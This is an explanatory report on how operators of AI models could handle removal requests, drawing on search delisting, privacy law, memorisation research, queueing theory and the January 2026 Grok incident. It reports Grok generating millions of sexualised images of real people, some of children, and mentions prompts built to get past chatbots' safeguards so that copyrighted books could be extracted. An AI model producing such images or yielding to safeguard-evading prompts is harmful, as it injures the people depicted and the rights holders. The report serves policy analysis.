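Google refuses to delist links more often than it agrees. By early 2018 it had removed 43.4% of almost 2.5 million links (Fortune, 2018). Over the first five years, to May 2019, about 502,000 people and organisations asked it to delist 3.2 million URLs, and it found that 45% qualified. *Five years of the right to be forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019) studied those requests and found that 17% of the removals concerned the requester's legal history, including crimes. Google therefore has years of practice with a harder case than the invented fraud conviction, because the conviction is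 real and Google must decide whether the public still needs to know about it.

Just 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests. In an earlier Google count, reported by Search Engine Land in 2018, the top 1,000 made 14.6% of requests but obtained 20.8% of delistings. Most were law firms and reputation management agencies. Perhaps they choose stronger cases or have learned how to word a request.

France's privacy regulator wanted Google to delist results worldwide. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law requires delisting only on the search engine's versions for EU countries, together with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. The court let national authorities order wider delisting in some cases. A model operator could copy this approach with a filter that depends on the user's location, but a weight edit would apply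 everywhere unless the operator ran separate checkpoints for Europe and the rest of the world.

Since 2018 the right to erasure has covered every organisation that holds personal data. Sun and colleagues studied the first five years, collecting 205 decisions in which European regulators found a violation and sorting them by cause. In 54 cases the organisation never answered the request, and in 25 it answered late. In 78 it misjudged whether an exception applied, and in 17 it told the person that it had deleted the data when it had not.

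### Cheap requests and the risk of refusing

At its September pace, Link-Busters reported about three times as many pirate links in a day as Google received URLs in five years of European privacy requests. Both kinds of request arrive through a web form, but a program can find and report a pirate link without anyone considering the case, while a privacy request needs a person with a grievance to explain why the link should be removed.

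Model operators could receive requests singly from individuals or in bulk from automated senders. A man who wants a false claim corrected will write once. A music publisher could have a program prompt a chatbot with every title in its catalogue and file a request whenever the answer contains a lyric. These requests would take almost no effort to send, but handling them could take far more work than delisting a URL, because Google only has to match an address while the operator must decide what to block and test the result. A volume of requests that Google handles easily could therefore overwhelm an operator that edits weights.

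YouTube's much lower abuse rates on its restricted tools suggest that a more demanding form would reduce false requests, but they don't prove it, since YouTube gives those tools to people who already have a good record. Privacy law also limits how much proof an operator can demand. Sun and colleagues found eight cases in which regulators objected to excessive checks, including one involving an Austrian service that demanded a physical signature. The question of how much proof to ask for comes up again when an operator checks a request.

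The second lesson is that incentives favour removal. A host that wrongly removes a video usually loses one video, while a host that wrongly refuses a notice may lose its protection from damages. Privacy law creates a similar incentive. Among the 205 decisions, Sun and colleagues found no case in which a regulator had punished an organisation for granting a request it should have refused, and they conclude that it may be prudent to grant requests in doubtful cases. That is sensible advice for a company but would be a poor rule for the public. People who lose access to a true story will rarely know, and they have no obvious complaint to bring to a privacy regulator, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of how often wrong removals happen.

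Google turned down more than half of the privacy requests even though regulators could, and sometimes did, fine it for wrong refusals, so liability evidently isn't the only influence on its decisions. Google also has a commercial interest in complete search results and pays people to review each case, and a wrong refusal usually leads only to an order to delist.

A model operator probably has less reason than a search engine to resist removal requests, at least when it can comply with a filter. Few customers would notice if a chatbot stopped discussing one private person, and adding a blocklist entry takes almost no work. Each weight edit, however, risks damage that customers would notice, so an operator might grant nearly every request and still avoid editing the weights.

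### Returning material and public records

Removed links come back under new addresses. TorrentFreak's *Link-Busters Reports its Three Billionth 'Pirate' URL to Google Search* describes how, after a crackdown, the pirate library Z-Library returned with hundreds of new domain names, each with millions of URLs. To counter this, Google accepts notices for pages it has not indexed yet and keeps those pages out of future results. By November 2026, such pages made up 54% of the URLs reported that month, according to Van der Sar.

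This lesson applies well to generative models, though the material can return by other routes, such as a reworded prompt, a web search or a new model trained on a copy that the developer missed. Google's advance blocking works because each page has one address. A lyric can at least be matched against a stored text, but the nerve agent instructions have no fixed wording to match. An operator can still copy the practice of keeping each removal on file and applying it to future systems.

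Outside checks have depended on published records. Urban and colleagues needed the Lumen archive for their sampling. Even a neglected record can be useful. Google's public copyright dashboard stopped updating in early May 2026 and still showed 17.9 billion URLs seven months later. Google gave no explanation, but it kept updating the bulk file, so a journalist was able to download 16 gigabytes of data and find the 3.4 billion URLs missing from the dashboard.

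Model operators can't simply publish their removal records. An entry such as "do not say that this man went to prison for fraud" would spread the claim it is meant to stop, and readers could learn how to get the nerve agent instructions from a record of the researcher's report. Even private records carry some risk. Sun and colleagues include a case in which Belgium's regulator reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about erasure requests.

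Operators could still publish the number of requests of each type, the shares granted, contested and reversed, and whether they changed a filter or the weights. They could also let vetted researchers inspect a random sample of the full records under confidentiality. Such disclosure matters more for models than for search, because anyone can check whether a link has gone, but a user who gets no answer from a chatbot can't tell whether it is blocking the information or never learned it. The 17 organisations that falsely reported a deletion also suggest that operators' own reports should not be the only evidence.

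### An appeal without an uploader

A search engine can remove a single URL and later restore it. The page's publisher knows what was removed and has a reason to object. A fact in a model has no such address, which is largely why *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* (Higa, Bedikian and Costa, 2025) calls the right unworkable for models. The fact also has no uploader, so even if a filter suppresses it perfectly, nobody is left to object if the suppression was wrong.

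Courts may reinforce this. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Munich Regional Court, in a case about false claims in Google's AI Overviews, treated these generated summaries above search results as Google's own content. If an answer counts as the operator's own content, only the operator has a formal interest in defending it, and the operator often has little reason to do so.

YouTube has shown that a company can add an appeal when it creates a new kind of removal. It lets people report videos that imitate their face or voice with AI, and in August 2026 it gave uploaders four grounds for disputing such claims (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A removal request for a model has no uploader to dispute it, so somebody else would have to, and there are at least four candidates.

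The most obvious person to contest a removal is the user who asked the question. The chatbot could state that a removal request limits its answer and offer a review. But telling users that someone has had information removed invites suspicion that the person has something to hide. Bing avoids this in Europe by linking to a general notice on all search results pages, and a chatbot could show a similar notice with every answer about a named person. A worse problem is that few users would ask for a review, if YouTube's dispute rate is any guide. For dangerous material, a review button would also help attackers find the filter's limits.

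Someone with the same name as the requester has a stronger interest. If the chatbot refuses to discuss anyone with that name, a plumber who shares it may lose customers because of a stranger's request. The operator doesn't know he exists, so it can't notify him. It could open its appeal form to people who don't use the service, but he would first have to discover the problem.

The closest equivalent to an uploader is the author of the underlying information. A journalist who reported a real conviction, for example, can explain why it still matters. But operators usually can't trace an answer to particular articles, and an invented claim has no author. Notifying publishers can also be unlawful. Google used to tell websites when it delisted their pages for privacy reasons. Sweden's regulator found that Google had no legal basis for passing this information on, and fined it 7 million euros in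 a case that included this practice.

The last of the four options is an independent advocate, whom operators would pay but not appoint. The advocate would review a random sample of granted requests, plus every request about a public figure or a large subject such as chemistry, and would argue for restoration where a removal went too far. The advocate would not need to know who had asked the blocked question or who wrote the source. However, this option would cost money, the advocate might become too close to the companies, and one more person would read sensitive requests. Sampling would also miss nearly every individual error at the volume of copyright requests Google receives. At a few thousand requests a year, the option looks manageable and is probably the best of the four. Complaints from users and namesakes could help the advocate find cases.

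The DMCA's deadline needs changing too. Restoring a lyric when the songwriter doesn't respond within two weeks seems fair, since she can complain again. But it would be reckless to restore sexual pictures or weapon instructions by default, so those removals should stand until someone has decided the appeal. In every case the operator should start with a filter, because deleting a blocklist entry undoes the removal exactly, as restoring a link does for Google, whereas reversing one weight edit after many others is much harder.

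## Checking a request and defining what to remove

An operator that receives a removal request must check who is asking, whether its model produces the material, and whether the request is justified. If it grants the request, someone must rewrite the complaint as a specification that describes the unwanted output precisely enough for two testers to agree on whether an answer contains it. OpenAI has published its process for personal data, so this section uses the case of the man with the invented prison term as its main example.

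### Who is asking

OpenAI accepts requests from anyone, with or without a ChatGPT account. On its web form, the man has to list the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, link to the chats where they appear, explain precisely why OpenAI should remove the details, and prove his identity, such as with a government-issued ID. A representative can submit the request for him, but OpenAI may ask for proof of authority.

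An ID proves a requester's name, but not that a chatbot's answer is about that person. Matching the two is easy if the answer includes the person's town and employer, but may be impossible if it contains only a name that thousands of people share. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI may be unable to confirm that information belongs to a requester with a common name if no email address or phone number distinguishes them from others. When such a person asks what the training data contains about them, OpenAI says only whether their name appears. Canadian regulators accepted that matching is technically hard, but found that OpenAI was doing too little to give people access to their information and that its approach to corrections "left some gaps".

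OpenAI has a reason to be strict, since blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. But the rule works badly for an invented claim. If no source supports the claim about anyone with that name, the operator could suppress the claim without blocking the name, and it would hardly matter which namesake had complained. If the claim is true of another person with that name, the answer needs a detail that distinguishes the two. In both cases the operator has to look for a source, which is more work than checking an ID.

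Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has also pressed for better procedures. In October 2026 it announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the commitments include better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem.

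Forged documents also make requests harder to check. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), which is about people asking for copies of their data, warns that fraudsters can use AI to make false IDs and letters of authority. It advises organisations to check contact details against their own records and, if in doubt about a representative, to contact the person they claim to represent. A model operator often can't make these checks, because it has no records for people who have never used its chatbot.

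The operator needs to check different things for the other requesters. The songwriter may have transferred her rights to a publisher, so the operator needs to know who controls them now. False copyright notices are common enough to justify asking for proof. The researcher who reports nerve agent instructions doesn't need to prove identity or ownership, because the operator can check the report by repeating the test.

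### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Anyone can edit a screenshot, and even a genuine one may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for a crime story with the man as the villain. A chat link is better because the reviewer can read more of the conversation. OpenAI also recommends sending any web addresses the chats refer to. These help show whether the claim came from a web page or from the model.

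The prompt itself may contain the material. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a user who supplies the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and tells a chatbot to repeat it. Repeating the sentence is not evidence that the chatbot memorised the book. The question "Why did he go to prison for fraud?" similarly supplies the claim that he was convicted and encourages the model to explain it as fact. A reviewer should also ask neutral questions, such as who the man is and what he does.

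Short matches are also unreliable. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, of exact or nearly exact text before treating a match as memorised, because a model can produce a short phrase by chance. Cooper wrote the note after people considering lawsuits asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. The paper counted matches of only five words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall. For 24 of the 243 book and model pairs, it reported that 20–51% of the book was memorised, although no answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target passage. Cooper accepts that the paper also found some long, genuine copies.

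As a negative control, a good test also runs the same procedure on text the model can't have seen, such as a book published after its training, where any apparent memorisation is a false alarm.

The 37-word standard is a rule for scientific claims about memorisation. It does not decide whether a shorter passage infringes copyright, and it is unsuitable for phone numbers, which can do harm at ten digits. The complaint about the false conviction doesn't need to meet it either, because the man objects to what the chatbot says about him, regardless of where the statement came from.

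### How many attempts a test needs

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt produces the material. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, start from the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail, which is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

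$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and to make that chance at least $q$, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The table applies these formulas to three values of $p$.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of seeing it within 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | 17 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The 16.2% comes from an experiment by Hayes and colleagues, who gave Pythia 12B, a small research model, the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data. The standard test, which picks the most probable token at every step, recorded a failure because the output diverged from the original after 36 correct tokens, where the correct next token was only the second most probable. With ordinary random sampling, the model reproduced the whole 50-token continuation about once in six attempts.

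A failed attempt therefore proves very little. If $n$ attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below roughly $3/n$ (for large $n$). Three hundred failures suggest that $p$ is below 1%, but a chatbot that answers the same question a million times could still produce the material thousands of times. $p$ may also be much higher for another wording.

Exact matching misses copies with a few words changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Meta's Llama 1 13B. The model produced the exact continuation with a probability of 14.3%, but counting two near-copies as well raised the total to 35.8%. Estimating such risks reliably by sampling takes about 100,000 samples when the true rate is 0.1%. They instead search systematically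 for the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk with about as much computation as 20 samples.

This method requires the probability that the model assigns to each token. The operator has these probabilities but the songwriter typically doesn't, so it makes sense for her to supply the lyric and one example and for the operator to measure. The operator should also sample answers from the finished chatbot, whose filters and refusal training may hide text that the weights still contain.

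### Some books and hardly any of others

The songwriter can't rely on general statistics about memorisation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%.

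| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on a collection that contains both books. Across random passages from that collection, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6%, although it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Neither a low average nor a high figure for *Harry Potter* is therefore good evidence about the song named in a complaint, which may be far more famous than a typical passage or far more obscure than *Harry Potter*.

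In control tests on books published after the Llama models were trained, the procedure found only copyright notices and popular quotations. But Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still continue quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that appear in one such book. A long match shows that a model has memorised the words, but not which document it learned them from. The songwriter's lyric could have come from a licensed site, a fan page or both.

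Deployed chatbots vary just as much. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts in 2025 to recover the same Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. The attempts recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. Most of the experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the other two needed prompts designed to get past their safeguards. An operator should record which kind of prompt worked, because under the Munich court's reasoning the kind of prompt can affect who is liable.

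### The decision on the merits

When OpenAI reviews a request to remove personal data, it weighs factors including the person's role in public life, the information's accuracy, age and sensitivity, the harm it may do, and the public interest in it. Information about someone who was a child at the time generally gets more protection. No single factor is decisive, but a strong one may outweigh several others, so reviewers have a lot of discretion.

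Nearly every consideration favours removing the claim about the man with the invented conviction, since he is a private person and the claim is false and damaging, but he will have difficulty proving that it is false. OpenAI says it judges accuracy from the information supplied with the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It asks for reliable supporting evidence, but few people have a document showing that something never happened. Some countries issue certificates of a clean criminal record, though he would then have to send another sensitive document to the company he is complaining about. Since the operator's own model produced the claim, it would be fairer for the operator to search for a source first and remove the claim if it finds none.

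A real conviction is harder to judge. Careful reviewers could well disagree about, for example, a financial adviser who went to prison for fraud twenty years ago. The age of the case favours removal, especially if the answer leaves out a successful appeal. But OpenAI considers whether information helps users assess professional services, and an adviser's clients have an obvious interest in knowing about fraud. The public interest is stronger if the source is an official register, though OpenAI says this does not mean the information should stay available indefinitely.

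It is unclear how many such decisions OpenAI makes. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2024.

| Type of request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 (1.7%) |
| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 (1.4%) |

These totals do not separate requests about account data, such as a user's own chats, from requests about what ChatGPT says to other people, so they don't measure the number of removal requests. Most of the requests probably concern account data. OpenAI gives an unverifiable account as an example reason for denying a request, and its average response time was under 72 hours. Google's delisting reviews take longer and end in refusal far more often.

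### Writing the specification

The complaint "Stop saying I went to prison" is clear, but an engineer can't test a fix without knowing which wordings count, which answers should stay the same, and where the change applies. A specification for the man's request could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Any claim or hint that he committed fraud, faced charges for it or went to prison |
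| Person | His full name together with his town, profession or employer |
| Aliases | Nickname, initials, common misspellings, spellings in other alphabets, and descriptions such as "the owner of" his firm |
| Paraphrases | "Ex-convict", "did time", "a four-year sentence", or a plain "yes" to "Has he been in prison?" |
| Material to keep | True facts about his work, answers about his namesakes (including any real convictions), and general questions about fraud |
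| Languages | English and the other languages used where he lives and works |
| Products | The chatbot with and without web search, its voice mode, and the interface that other companies use |
| Model versions | Every version in service and every later one |
| Pass mark | No false claim in 300 answers for each combination of language, product and version, and no loss of the material to keep |

The reply "He has no fraud conviction" is true, but it still connects his name with fraud, and a user who had only asked about his job would wonder why the chatbot brought it up. The specification could allow this reply only when the user asks about a conviction. The reply "I can't discuss this person" avoids the false claim but doesn't meet the requirement to keep the facts about his work.

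Each extra field also adds to the testing. Three languages, three products and two model versions make 18 combinations, and 300 answers for each come to 5,400 for one request. An operator with a thousand such requests would need 5.4 million answers, and a person or program would have to judge each one. The operator would probably test the most likely routes fully and sample the rest.

The songwriter's specification is simpler in one way, because a program can compare answers with her lyric. It still has to set a minimum length for a match, allow for changed words, and let the model discuss the song or quote a line. For the woman whose face appears in sexual pictures, the target is any sexual picture in which people would recognise her. Testing for that may require photographs of her, which the operator would have to guard. The nerve agent request is the hardest, because specialists would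 have to write both the forbidden questions and the harmless chemistry questions, and keep the forbidden ones secret.

The operator then stores the specification in the removal record with the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, and later adds the change it made. The record should include how often the model produced the material before the change. If the false claim appeared in only 0.5% of answers, an unchanged model would still give 100 clean answers in a row 61% of the time. The operator doesn't need to keep a copy of the man's ID after checking it.

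### Duplicates and requests written by AI

A songwriter, her publisher and a collecting society may all complain about the same lyric. One specification can cover all three requests, but each requester needs a separate reply, and any legal deadline runs separately for each. The operator should not merge requests about two men who share a name, because that could attach one man's correction to the other, or block output about a man who wants customers to find him. If someone reports that removed material has reappeared under a new wording, the operator should reopen the old record and extend the list of paraphrases, because closing the report as a duplicate would hide a failed removal.

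Duplicates may become more common as people use chatbots to write their complaints. Greece's data protection authority reported a significant increase in complaints drafted with AI (Koumpouras, 2026, *Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων*). Irish commissioners facing a similar surge advised people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). Ireland's regulator received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, but concluded only 12% more (Telecompaper, *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*). Those totals cover complaints of every kind, so they don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

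The ICO says AI-assisted requests for personal data are often long, repetitive and unclear. They may cite foreign laws or court cases that don't exist, or mix several rights with a complaint about service. Public bodies report similar problems with freedom-of-information requests, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers have noticed that some people may feed the reply back into the chatbot, which then drafts another broad request. Given and Hong warn in *No human in the loop?* (2026) that this could produce an open-ended cycle of correspondence.

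None of these sources counts removal requests to model operators, but the same tools can write them, and the legal advice probably applies to them as well. A request remains valid even if a chatbot wrote it and got the law wrong. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026), in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, add that length alone doesn't make a request complex enough to justify a later deadline. An organisation can ask for clarification if it really needs it, but refusing a request as excessive requires objective evidence, such as a pattern of repeated requests.

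A form with fixed fields, like OpenAI's, helps reviewers more than trying to detect AI-written text. They can open the chat link, test the claim and ignore any invented case law. Chatbots could even improve requests by helping people fill in those fields, since a requester may not think to mention a nickname or the other languages in which people ask about them.

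## Deciding which requests to handle first

An operator with more requests than its reviewers can check at once has to decide which people will wait longer. Hospitals and social networks face the same problem, and queueing theory applies to removal requests with few changes.

### Open cases and waiting time

Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory, connects the number of open cases with the time each one stays open:

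$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of open cases, $\lambda$ the average number that arrive each day, and $W$ the average number of days from arrival to closure. If 500 requests arrive each day and each takes ten days to close, the operator has 5,000 open cases on average. The formula holds whatever order reviewers handle the cases in.

Little's law provides a check on an operator's published figures. An operator that receives 500 requests a day and has 20,000 open must be taking 40 days on average, which is longer than the month that European privacy law normally allows for a reply. The law also applies to each stage separately. If requests arrive at the same rate but take ten days on average, 5,000 are open at a time. If four of those ten days are spent waiting for requesters to send missing documents, 2,000 of the open cases are at that stage, and hiring reviewers would not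 shorten it.

Little's law assumes that the queue is not growing steadily. If 500 requests arrive each day and reviewers close only 480, the backlog grows by 7,300 cases a year. Reordering the cases cannot stop the backlog from growing, but it can reduce the harm done while people wait.

### Harm per hour of work

Suppose a case causes $c$ units of harm per hour of delay and needs $p$ hours of work. The standard rule, which scheduling theorists call Smith's rule, is to handle cases in order of $c/p$, highest first.

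Case A causes 10 units of harm an hour and takes two hours to handle, so its rank value is 10/2 = 5. Case B causes only 3 units an hour but takes 15 minutes, so its rank value is 3/0.25 = 12. Suppose one reviewer handles both. Handling B first limits B's harm to 0.75 units, while A stays open for 2.25 hours and causes 22.5, for a total of 23.25. Handling A first results in 20 units from A and 6.75 from B, for a total of 26.75, so the reviewer should start with B even though A causes more harm per hour.

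Handling B first causes less harm because it makes A wait an extra 15 minutes, which adds 2.5 units of harm, while handling A first makes B wait two extra hours, which adds 6. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a longer queue. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order produces the ranking by $c/p$, which has the lowest total harm. The proof requires harm to build up at a steady rate until the work is finished.

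An operator can often do better by splitting a case in two. If 15 minutes of A's two hours go into an emergency block that stops 90% of the harm, the block has a priority of $9/0.25 = 36$, well ahead of B, while the rest of A has a priority of only $1/1.75$, or about 0.6. Blocking A, then handling B, then finishing A reduces the total harm from 23.25 units to 6. This reduction is the main argument for starting with an emergency block and making a lasting change later. The delay also gives the operator time to collect lasting changes and make them in batches. However, the unfinished part of A now ranks very low, so the operator needs a way to make sure it gets done.

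### Scoring severity

An operator could estimate harm per hour, which nobody can measure directly, by scoring each request from 0 to 3 on four questions: how irreversible the harm is, how many people the output reaches or could hurt, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how easily an ordinary user can reproduce the output. The operator should run its own tests to answer the last question, because requesters have a reason to exaggerate.

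The operator has to choose how to convert points into harm per hour, since a score of 10 isn't simply twice as bad as a score of 5. For example, each extra point could double the harm per hour. The table applies this rule to the four example requests, using invented but plausible scores and working times.

| Request | Irreversible | Exposure | Vulnerable | Easy to reproduce | Total | Harm per hour | Hours to first block | Rank value |
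|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures of the woman | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 2,048 | 0.5 | 4,096 |
| Invented prison term | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Nerve agent instructions | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Song lyric | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 32 | 0.5 | 64 |

The woman's request comes first, as most people would expect. The man's request comes before the songwriter's because an employer who reads about a prison sentence may never tell him why he lost the job, whereas a court can award the songwriter money later.

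The tie between a nerve agent and a song lyric is clearly wrong. It arises partly from the eight hours specialists would need to repeat the test and decide what to block. A crude block on the whole topic might take half an hour, and if it stopped all the harm, the nerve agent report would have a rank value of 1,024. The scale also stops at 3, so it can't distinguish harm to dozens of people from harm to thousands. A sensible operator would send any report that could plausibly involve mass deaths straight to specialists, who don't handle lyrics anyway.

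### Deadlines and old cases

A privacy request that ranks low for harm still needs a reply within the statutory time, so the operator should work out the latest time it can safely start each case. If a request has a 48-hour deadline, needs two hours of work and gets a ten-hour safety margin, it moves to the front of the queue after 36 hours unless someone has already started it. The operator also has to add up the work due by each deadline. If 60 hours of work are due tomorrow and the staff can do only 40, no order will meet every deadline, and the operator has to find more reviewers or use an extension where the law permits one.

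Sorting the whole queue by deadline would be worse, though. The nerve agent report has no statutory deadline and would go last.

In a busy queue, new arrivals can indefinitely overtake cases that have a low rank value and no urgent deadline. One way to prevent this is to raise a case's value as it ages, for example by multiplying it by $1 + d/5$ after $d$ days. A case that starts at 2 then reaches 14 after 30 days and passes a new arrival like B. Another is to reserve a tenth of all reviewing time for the oldest cases. The reserved share is probably safer, because in an overloaded system every case ages and the multiplier gradually turns the ranking into first come, first served. It would also suit cases that already have an emergency block but whose second half is unfinished.

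### Doubtful cases and human review

Severity may also be uncertain. If a report has a 5% chance of involving 200 units of harm an hour and otherwise involves 1 unit, its expected harm is about 11 units an hour, although the most likely figure is 1. The operator should rank the report by its expected harm and have someone check it briefly, since ten minutes of testing may show whether the harm is 200 units an hour or 1.

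Social networks have had to decide which doubtful cases people should review. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a system in which a program provisionally decides what to do with each post, chooses which posts to send to reviewers, and picks the next one for review. In the model, a wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or people stop viewing the post.

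Platforms typically send human reviewers the cases where the program's estimate of average harm is close to zero. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviewers' time. Suppose that half the removal requests of one kind concern output that does 1 unit of harm a day, and the other half concern useful output worth 1 unit a day. Without review, either keeping or removing the output loses an average of 0.5 units a day. In a second kind, nine out of ten requests concern useful output worth 2 units a day, and one in ten concerns output that does 10 units of harm a day. Leaving the output alone is the better guess, but it still loses an average of 1 unit a day. Reviewing a request of the second kind therefore prevents twice as much loss, even though the average harm is further from zero.

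Lykouris and Weng's program sends a post to human reviewers only if the harm that review could prevent outweighs the extra delay for other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, a post must involve more preventable harm to join it. They measure each policy's excess harm relative to an idealised planner that knows the arrival rates and reviewing capacity. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the excess from relying only on the program or only on people can grow about 100-fold, while the guaranteed limit on the excess from their method grows only tenfold.

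They also let the program send people some posts mainly to learn from their answers, but keep at most one such post waiting at a time. An operator could similarly review a few low-scoring removal requests each day to check its scores.

The model doesn't fully apply to removal requests because it assumes that a reviewer always discovers the true harm, which is doubtful for something like a twenty-year-old fraud conviction. Also, a platform can leave most posts unreviewed, while many people who send a removal request have a legal right to an answer. The method is better suited to deciding which requests get a provisional block and which get a long investigation.

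### Grok in January 2026

Sometimes the operator should work on a fix that covers many requests before handling them one by one. Suppose 1,000 people each report pictures that do 3 units of harm an hour, and each report takes 15 minutes to handle. Each report has a rank value of 12, and handling them all takes 250 hours. If the operator could instead restrict the model's ability to make such pictures in 40 hours, that job would have a rank value of $3{,}000/40 = 75$ and should come first.

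Something similar happened with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot with requests to undress real people in photographs. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children.

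If the women had reported only one in ten of the 1.8 million images, X would have received 20,000 reports a day. At five minutes per report, X would have needed more than 200 full-time reviewers, and a two-day turnaround would have left 40,000 cases open at any time. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Even a much larger team would only have deleted existing images, without stopping Grok from generating more.

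X restricted the feature in two steps. On January 8 it limited Grok's image creation in public replies to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. But the technology site TechSpot found that free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by holding a finger on an image in the app. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal, the German broadcaster DW reported.

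AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from late December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share on X had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. The drop came before or just as X announced the second step, so the announcement can't explain all of it. X may have introduced the block earlier than it said, and some users may have lost interest.

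The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports Virginia's claims that the paid-only limit merely made the abuse "profitable" and that X misled the public about its January changes. The company, which has renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

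So the case supports restricting an ability before working through individual reports, as long as the restriction covers every route to it. Even then, people may move to other services. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that production on three websites withstood both the US House's passage of the Take It Down Act and the closure of a large deepfake site. A restriction also doesn't remove pictures already in circulation, so the individual requests still need handling.

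Regulators moved too slowly to replace quick action by the operator. Britain's Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12 and was still gathering evidence in mid-October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which targets the capability itself, took effect only in early December.

### Trusted flaggers

An operator can also rank requests by who sends them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, does this for "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in a type of illegal content, but leaves the decision on each notice to the platform. Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices within a flagger's field and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*.

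National regulators award trusted flagger status to EU-based organisations that are competent, accurate and independent of the platforms. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on their notices and what the platforms did about them. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* justifies giving their notices priority on the grounds that they should be more accurate than an average user's. This makes sense in a queue because a reliable notice takes less time to check and so has a higher rank value.

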